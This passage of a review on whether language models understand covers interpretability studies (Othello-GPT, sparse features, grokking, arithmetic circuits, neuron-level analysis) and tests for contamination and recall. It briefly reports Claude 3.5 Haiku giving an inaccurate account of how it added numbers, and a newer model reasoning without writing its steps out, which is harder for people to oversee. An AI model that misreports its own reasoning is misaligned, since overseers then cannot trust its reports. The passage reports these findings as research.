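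The proposal is attractive because it avoids a yes-or-no dispute, but it assumes one of the disputed points, that LLMs contain correlations and not compact models. The division of labour also looks less secure than it did in 2023. Keller and Eisenmann mention that LLMs reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year and recall is of limited use.

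### What "understanding" could mean

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "understanding" to mean different things. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort the possible meanings without choosing among them. They start from claims of the form "S understands T". The system S might be an LLM, an LLM with a search engine, or an LLM together with the person prompting it. The target T might be English grammar, falling objects or a particular patient.

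The two core accounts of understanding are model-based, where understanding is a matter of what the system has inside it, such as a world model, and ability-based, where it is a matter of what the system can do. Either account can be combined with a requirement about history (the system must have acquired its model or ability through a suitable connection to the thing understood) or about experience (the system must feel something).

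Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. On a test of times that mostly appear in the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. The figures below are invented and describe a ball slowed by the air.

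| Time, seconds | Actual fall, metres | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 19.6 |
| 2.5 | 28.9 | no entry | 30.6 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 44.1 |

An ability-based account of understanding needs to specify which abilities count, and a single benchmark rarely covers them. If understanding were just the test score, LOOK-UP would understand falling objects better than EQUATION, which few people would accept. An ability-based account can avoid this conclusion by counting performance on new cases. At 2.5 seconds, EQUATION comes within about 6%, while LOOK-UP has no answer. Changing g to 1.6 also makes EQUATION work on the moon, where there is no air.

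On a model-based account, EQUATION counts as understanding more, whatever its test score, because it represents how distance depends on time. The score is only evidence of understanding, and here it is misleading. But a system may have a model without using it, which is a problem for such accounts. For example, a student who has memorised Newton's law but keeps misapplying it doesn't understand gravity very well.

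If understanding requires a certain kind of history, the comparison is less one-sided. LOOK-UP's entries may come from measurements of real objects, which would connect the program to those objects, even if not to gravity in general. EQUATION's history is unspecified, but its formula is good evidence that real measurements influenced it somehow. If understanding requires experience, that requirement doesn't distinguish the two programs.

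Whether a system understands someone can depend on its history, even when nothing else differs. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learnt about a patient called Alex. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Many people would say that it understands only the first Alex, although its internal model and abilities fit both equally well.

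### One classifier and one language model

Strawberries are useful for comparing a classifier with an LLM because they are one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, class 949. Chen and colleagues use this category to show how a network's training history determines what its output is about. The network outputs only a number, and that number is about strawberries because the training photographs showed strawberries and people labelled them as such. The table extends the comparison to InstructGPT, which takes only text as input.

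| Account of understanding | ResNet-50 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to recognise strawberries in photographs | Yes, in ordinary ones | No |
| Ability to answer questions about strawberries | No | Yes, with errors |
| Internal model of strawberries | Only of how they look, mostly in local detail | Disputed |
| Added requirement of history | Met, through photographs and labels | Met, if writers' contact with strawberries counts |
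| Added requirement of experience | No evidence that it is met | No evidence that it is met |

Which model seems to understand strawberries better depends on the ability tested. ResNet-50 can find the strawberry in a picture but cannot predict what would happen to one left in a warm kitchen for two weeks. InstructGPT can make that prediction but cannot process the picture. A model such as LLaVA can do both. This makes it more general, but it does not affect the argument that understanding requires experience.

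Perhaps surprisingly, the classifier's training history connects it to strawberries more directly than InstructGPT's does. Light from actual strawberries produced the classifier's training photographs, and a worker looked at each one. InstructGPT is connected to strawberries through what people chose to write. Chen and colleagues point out that synthetic training data weaken the connection further, even when they improve performance. If understanding depends on this connection, a newer LLM trained partly on other models' text could understand strawberries less well than an older one while answering more questions about them.

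*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defends a version of the model-based account in which understanding comes in degrees. A system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. Storing every case separately doesn't count, because a real regularity has to be more compact than a list of the data. Freeborn thinks that many networks meet this standard in places, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of fragments that each work locally and rarely combine into a few general principles. ResNet-50's use of local detail fits that description well.

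Freeborn adds that people tend to confuse the question of whether an LLM understands language with the question of whether its understanding of language gives it any understanding of the world. InstructGPT might have an excellent model of how people write about strawberries and a poor model of the fruit itself, but its answers would often be the same if its model of the fruit were good. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should settle such questions by studying the models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments.

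## What is found inside the models

Pavlick's suggestion is easier to follow with a neural network than with a brain. Researchers can record every number that a network computes, change any of them and run it again. Working out what the numbers mean is harder. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to do this, began with image classifiers, so researchers were finding meaningful features inside networks before ChatGPT existed.

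### Curves, dogs and cars

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a close study of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner. Some of its units, or neurons, responded to curves at a particular angle. Others responded to dogs' heads facing left, and others to dogs' heads facing right. Neurons in a later layer combined these two and responded to heads facing either way.

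The weights showed how the network had built such detectors. One car detector had strong connections from window detectors in the upper part of its field and from wheel detectors in the lower part. Researchers call a group of connected parts that does one job a circuit.

Other neurons were puzzling, such as one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as evidence that neurons are not a natural unit to study, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. This was the usual view until researchers re-examined the same neuron in 2026.

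A dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 responds only to pictures. In language models, researchers have found features that respond to the same thing whether it is described in several languages or shown in photographs, and circuits that combine facts.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers. To look for a feature in some layer, they run the network on labelled inputs, some with the feature and some without, and collect the layer's list of numbers x each time. A linear probe learns a direction w and an offset b so that

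w · x + b

is positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe works on new inputs, the layer contains the information.

The network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A probe can also pick up something that tends to accompany the feature. For example, a probe trained on texts with and without politicians might detect politics in general. A probe with several layers of its own can also compute the feature instead of reading it from the network. The list of moves in a chess game determines where every piece stands, so a powerful enough probe could recover the board from the list alone, even if the network had never computed it.

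An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the internal numbers, usually along the direction that the probe found, and lets the network finish its calculation. If the feature means what the researcher thinks, the output should change predictably.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour, so a single move can alter discs all over the board.

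In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, but it learnt to make legal moves almost every time. To check that it had not just memorised games, they removed from the training data every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still made legal moves in those games.

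Li's team then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to tell whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many mistakes. Probes with an extra layer cut the error to 1.7%, but the extra layer might have computed part of the answer itself.

Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of that doubt the same year by changing the labels. Because the network predicts both players' moves, the researchers suspected that it represented discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were almost perfectly accurate.

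Li's team also changed the colour of a disc in the network's internal numbers, without changing the list of moves. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Nanda's team got a similar result by erasing a disc. So the network has a world model of the game, an internal representation that matches the board and that it uses to produce moves.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, plotted the probes' directions in two dimensions and found that those for neighbouring squares were next to each other, roughly reproducing the grid. They did not test whether the network uses this layout. Li's team had also seen a fainter version of the pattern with random projections of the moves, so part of it may come from the method.

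Othello is a small, closed world with exact rules, yet the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough when few empty squares were left. In 2024 other researchers found that the network also used many narrow rules. One rule updated the network's representation of certain squares only after a move to A4 with particular neighbours occupied. "Clock" neurons tracked how far the game had gone and favoured moves that are common late in the game, such as those to the edge.

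### A feature for one bridge

Nobody has a list of everything a large language model might represent, so training one probe at a time is slow. Looking at single neurons seemed hopeless if most of them responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for this was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of all the neurons' values.

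A layer of 4,096 neurons can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. But two directions chosen at random are usually within two degrees of a right angle, so a network could use far more than 4,096 directions to represent features, with a little interference between them. The interference stays small because few features are relevant at any one moment (a text about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics).

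Sparse autoencoders are networks that try to recover these directions. Given a layer's numbers x, an autoencoder writes them as a sum of directions from a long learnt list, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each f is how active that feature is. Its training loss is

|x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

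In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text in several languages, whether the text named the bridge or only described it. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge, not to other bridges or landmarks. Another feature responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries and wormholes. A later study found a feature for eyes that also responded to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

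To test the bridge feature's causal effect, the team fixed it at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but this time it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

The feature clearly affects what Claude writes. The test is less informative about what the feature does at ordinary strength, because a value ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use. Autoencoders can also find features that look meaningful in networks with random weights, so a readable list of features is, on its own, weak evidence that the network uses them in its computation.

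### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers next tested whether a model combines features to reach an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. If it worked out the answer in two steps, a feature for Texas should be active between the prompt and the answer, although the prompt never mentions Texas.

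The researchers found features for Texas that became active after those for Dallas. Together with features for naming a capital, these raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt had not changed, so this is strong evidence that the model retrieved the capital of whichever state's features were active.

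A weaker direct path also led from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route. The team traced these paths in a simplified copy of the model, and the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Facts seem to be stored mainly in the parts of each layer that don't do attention. In the simplest case, a large weight connecting a Golden Gate Bridge feature to a San Francisco feature would make the first activate the second. Real models spread a fact over many weights and often use several routes at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, including football, while the name activates the feature for basketball and suppresses those for other sports.

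### From memorised sums to a rule

A researcher at OpenAI discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The small network had memorised its training examples and then, much later, began to get new ones right. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network.

Their network had one layer, and they trained it only on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. There are 12,769 such sums. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the sums it had not been trained on, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%.

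It had learnt to treat numbers as positions on a circle. For a number a, it computed the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combined the values for a and b with a standard formula:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A matching formula gives the sine. The network could then score every possible answer c by how close it was to the right position:

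score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the frequencies. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network never has to subtract 113.

With a single circle at k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 would score 1, but 12 and 14 would each score 0.998. The network used five frequencies instead. The table shows the scores if all five count equally.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
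|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 12 or 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 29 or 110 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The wrong answers in the last row are the ones that come closest, and they still score only about half as much as 13.

Nanda's team tested this account by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network. At various points in training, they measured how well the network performed with only the memorised answers or only the rule. They found that the rule had been developing gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. That accuracy rose steeply only when training began to remove the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drove this removal, and networks trained without such a penalty did not grok.

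This is the clearest case of a network replacing memorised examples with a rule. But the network is tiny, does only one task, and trained on one small table thousands of times, whereas GPT-3's training made less than one full pass through most of its text.

### Addition and subtraction in Llama

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The prompts were arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 reads and writes any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step rather than digit by digit.

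The team first located the parts of the model that mattered for arithmetic. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one part with the value it had for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where non-attention parts in the second half of the model produced the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the arithmetic problems. It needed only about 200 neurons in each of those later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons.

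Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others depended on whether a number was odd or even. Each rule slightly raised the score of the right answer, and these increases added up. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind.

They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other sums. Other rules still pushed towards the answer, so accuracy did not drop to zero. When the model got a sum wrong, it was because the rules that applied had pushed slightly less towards the right answer, not because too few rules applied.

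Nikankin and colleagues also followed a Pythia model through its training. The rules accumulated gradually from the earliest saved copy that was good at arithmetic, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Nothing like grokking appears to have happened, at least from that point on. However, the team identified the types of rule by eye, and a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently.

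Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds by combining partial answers. For 36 + 59, one path estimates a total near 92, while another works out that the last digit is 5. Together these give 95. Yet when Lindsey's team asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, an explanation that presumably came from its training text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found more generally, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that a model can report only a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically.

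The grokked network and the Llama method have more in common than the labels "understanding" and "a set of tricks" suggest. Both add up several imprecise votes, and Llama's combination of a rough size and an exact last digit is a sound way to find a sum. The main difference is that one formula generates all five of the grokked network's votes and covers every case, whereas Llama uses many rules with gaps between them.

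### A map of Manhattan

A patchwork of rules can perform almost perfectly on ordinary tests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed this with Manhattan's street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers to predict the next turn.

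By the usual measures, the models had learnt the city's layout. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible at the intersection in question, and they usually found the shortest route. A probe could also recover the current location from their internal numbers.

To show why the share of legal moves is a poor measure, Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

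They therefore compared whole continuations instead of single moves. Suppose q is a true situation, such as being at a certain corner, and s is any sequence of turns that leads there. A model has recovered the map if

L_model(s) = L_true(q)

for every q and s, where L_true(q) is the set of routes that are really possible from q, and L_model(s) is the set that the model allows after s. Two rides that reach the same corner should leave the same routes open. Two rides that reach different corners should leave some different ones.

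The taxi models often failed these tests. The team reconstructed the street map that best fitted a model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. These faults also caused the models' route planning to break down when the team added detours. Models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles also did much worse on the new tests than on the usual ones.

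These results are compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network can use a representation of the board or the street grid in most situations and still lack a coherent model of the whole. But the results also show that a successful probe is weak evidence of a coherent model, since the taxi models passed that test too.

### Orbits and a skull

Vafa and other colleagues next tried planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. Johannes Kepler had also described those paths well, as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance:

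F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the network had learnt anything like Newton's law, the team gave it a small amount of information about a new task, predicting forces, and looked at how it generalised to other cases. If the network already represented planets in Newton's way, its predictions should have followed his law. Instead, the formula the team found to fit them was nonsensical.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that training on as many as 20 billion tokens had not helped. It attributes what such networks learn to their inductive biases, the kinds of solution their design makes easy to find. A plausible reason is that a transformer receives the planet's whole earlier path, so it can continue the curve without working out any force. This network had seen only orbits, whereas a language model's training text includes Newton's law, often with worked examples.

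In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that drew almost the same picture of a skull in different ways. Each network took a pixel's coordinates and gave its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting, and the others were trained by gradient descent. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact, while single changes in the trained networks tended to distort several parts at once. Kumar's team argued that large models may be fractured in the same way, with no single place where they represent something like symmetry.

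Freeborn gives a reason to expect fragments. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, the output is a surface made of flat patches joined at their edges. Training adjusts the patches to fit the examples, and they can fit well even if distant patches don't follow one principle. But the evidence from the skull comes from tiny networks and one picture, so the claim about large models is still a hypothesis. Grokking shows that gradient descent can sometimes find a unified solution, given the right penalty and enough time.

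### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz try to bring the evidence together in an account of understanding based on internal models. They take understanding to be the grasping of connections, and divide it into three tiers according to what is connected.

| Tier | What the model connects | Main example | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Different appearances of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature | Claude 3 Sonnet |
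| Facts | One feature with another, as they are connected in the world | The state of the Othello board | A small network trained only on Othello |
| Principles | Many facts, through one procedure | Modular addition | A one-layer network trained only on those sums |

The last column shows a weakness in the case for large models, because the best example of a principle comes from the smallest network. Beckmann and Queloz mention circuits in larger models, such as one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide where to break a line of text. That circuit is impressive, but its task is narrow. They do not count induction heads as grasping a principle, although induction heads apply one procedure to any tokens.

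They conclude that an LLM is a mixture of mechanisms of very different quality, which work in parallel like "a gigantic committee of drastically varying expertise". Other mechanisms can outweigh the good ones. For example, researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but the argument's content can override it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits.

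Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated a model's recall from its reasoning by removing weight components that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied passage.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too. They think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. This seems a fair description of people at their best, though many students also get through physics by matching problems to formulas. Either way, a long run of right answers cannot show which mechanism produced them, so identifying it depends on how easily people can examine the mechanisms directly.

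### Single neurons, reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is easier than the field had thought. He had worked with Olah on the 2020 study and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He had long accepted that neurons mix unrelated things, but now thinks he and others misread the examples. The neuron for cats and cars, for instance, was responding to a V shape that both have.

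Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping it the same size and training it on the same pictures. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer, but at least 99% were readable in the new version. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Around 7% have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2 to 4%.

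On this account, many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron also starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages are rough and depend on what counts as a single job.

Two studies in November supported much of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper still describes some neurons as genuinely mixed.

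In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model added the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it had a single effect on the output even though the subjects that activated it were unrelated. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but these generally stood for related concepts, so the fact could still be read from them.

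Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits need no more neurons than autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training. This method generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

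Knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing how the model works. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model's specialised blocks, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

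*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises other objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That figure could be right even if 90% of neurons have one main job, because most of the work is explaining how thousands of them combine.

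Anthropic's interpretability team has scaled back its long-standing aim of taking models apart fully and describing how the pieces interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on detecting and explaining unwanted behaviour in current models. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people reading its text may miss more of how it reaches an answer.

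## Telling generalisation from recall, from 2022

Most of what happens inside the largest models is still unexplained, so people judge them mainly by their answers. This was easier with specialised classifiers such as ResNet-50, for which sketches were a fair test of performance on unfamiliar pictures. CLIP, however, had trained on many sketches, and a large language model has trained on much of the text that a tester might borrow from. If the test is a bar exam, a famous riddle or a psychologist's experiment from the 1980s, the training text may have included both the question and its answer.

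### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose 30% of a test has leaked, and a model gets 95% of the leaked questions right but 60% of the others. Its score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%, about ten points higher than it would get on new questions. Outsiders can rarely correct for this, because few developers publish their training text.

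Developers can search the training text for strings of words that also occur in the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's arithmetic problems, but this misses paraphrases. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, and the usual word-matching checks did not detect the reworded questions.

One way to check for recall is to test models on new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write over a thousand problems similar in kind and difficulty to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The strongest models scored almost as well on the new problems, so their GSM8K scores owed little to recall.

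Once someone publishes new questions, later models may have trained on them. Testers can keep the questions private, though testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. Testers can also alter a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit above 8, it is 100. Seven plus two makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then one plus two plus six makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. This is the method children learn, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

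*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, both in their usual form and with a rule changed. In the changed versions, the models had to add in bases other than 10, write code for a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model might fail such a task only because it had ignored the new rule, so the team also asked easy questions about the rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (it is 20).

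On most of the changed tasks, the models did better than guessing but consistently worse than on the originals. They were better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. So they had learnt partly a general method and partly one tied to conditions common in text. People would also make more mistakes in base 9, but someone who understands carrying should get most of the sums right with enough time and paper.

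Models trained to reason at length before answering still had this problem at first. In 2025 Kai Yan and colleagues found that changing one phrase in elementary-school problems could reduce the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 by 60%. The best models of late 2026 do far better on ARC-AGI-3, a related and harder test in which they have to discover the rules of unfamiliar games.

### Likely answers

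A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 12 is no harder than decoding a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

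Accuracy also depended on how probable the right answer was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it reversed the order of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It could also convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but got a similar calculation wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

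Bayes' rule suggests why. For two possible answers A and B to a coded message,

P(A | message) / P(B | message) = [P(message | A) / P(message | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose a model's rough decoding of the letters favours the right word by 20 to 1, but a rival word is 50 times more common in text. The combined odds for the right word are 20 × 1/50, or 0.4 to 1, so the model picks the rival. A decoder that made no mistakes would rule out the rival however common it was. Relying on likely text is therefore a sensible way to guess when a calculation is unreliable, but it fails when the true answer is unusual.

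Writing out the steps helps, but it does not remove the effect of the answer's probability. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used ciphers because they separate the number of steps a task needs from how often the task appears online. Even with the steps written out, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Later that year, McCoy and colleagues tested an early version of o1, which scored 92% on the most probable sentences and 47% on the least probable. A model that can run code has an easier method, because a few lines of Python will decode any shift cipher.

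### Five small kiwis

In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. GPT-4o's average score was nearly the same as on the originals, while some small open models lost up to nine points.

The team also reported that a model's score varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone could produce a spread that large over 50 sets. For a model that averages 79%, the standard deviation of the score on a set of 100 is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points.

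Adding an irrelevant sentence to the problems had a more striking effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Additions of this kind lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points for GPT-4o, 17.5 for the early o1 and more than 65 for the worst model.

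School problems seldom contain a number that the pupil should ignore, so a model may have learnt to use every number it finds. Pupils make the same mistake, though less often. Newer models are much better at mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the long-open cycle double cover conjecture. Weakness in school arithmetic can no longer explain such mistakes in the best models, although a proof does not show whether the model that produced it would be distracted by an irrelevant number in a word problem.

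### Altered stories about belief

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief stories, in which a character misses a change that the child has seen. The story about Sam's hat, which Mia moved without his noticing, is one of these. Children usually start to pass these tests between the ages of four and six.

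Keller and Eisenmann review the results for language models. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories and better at recognising irony. But the tests came from earlier publications, which GPT-4 had probably trained on. GPT-4 scored about ten points below people on stories that another team wrote from scratch.

Michal Kosinski of Stanford tested models on 40 new tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Each task had a false-belief story, three versions in which the character knew the truth, and the reverse of all four. A model had to answer all eight correctly to pass, so one that always gave the usual false-belief answer would have passed none. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old child.

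In 2023, Tomer Ullman of Harvard took a different approach, making small changes to a standard test of theory of mind. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, not having looked inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone looking at it could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that the character would believe the label. It also failed on several other changes, and Ullman concluded that the models probably did not have a theory of mind.

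Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues then changed Ullman's stories one step at a time to see where the models went wrong. Many errors disappeared when the story stated that a person who looks at a transparent bag recognises what is in it. The models could evidently represent what a character believed once they had that physical fact, but they had failed to infer from "transparent" that she could see the popcorn. People learn this connection by looking through things and rarely need to write it down.

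This reply is convincing for the transparent bag, but it also supports part of Ullman's case, because a person who understands seeing and believing would not need the hint. A model that needs one will be unreliable in real conversations, where nobody provides it. Newer models have not improved steadily. In 2025 Andrei Lupu and colleagues built belief tests into Decrypto, a game of secret clues, and found that the latest reasoning models did significantly worse on them than some older models.

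### Potemkin understanding

GPT-4o could explain that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme. Asked whether its choice rhymed, it correctly said no. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues describe this example in a 2025 paper and call the pattern "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

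They also explain why an exam that works for people might not work for a model. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which gives an answer to every possible question x about it, and let f* be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Call the set of all human interpretations H. Examiners can then choose a small set of questions K such that, for every f in H,

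if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in K, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in K correctly therefore understands the concept. A language model's interpretation may lie outside H, and it can then answer every question in K correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The star-and-moon network likewise passed its ordinary test using the wrong rule.

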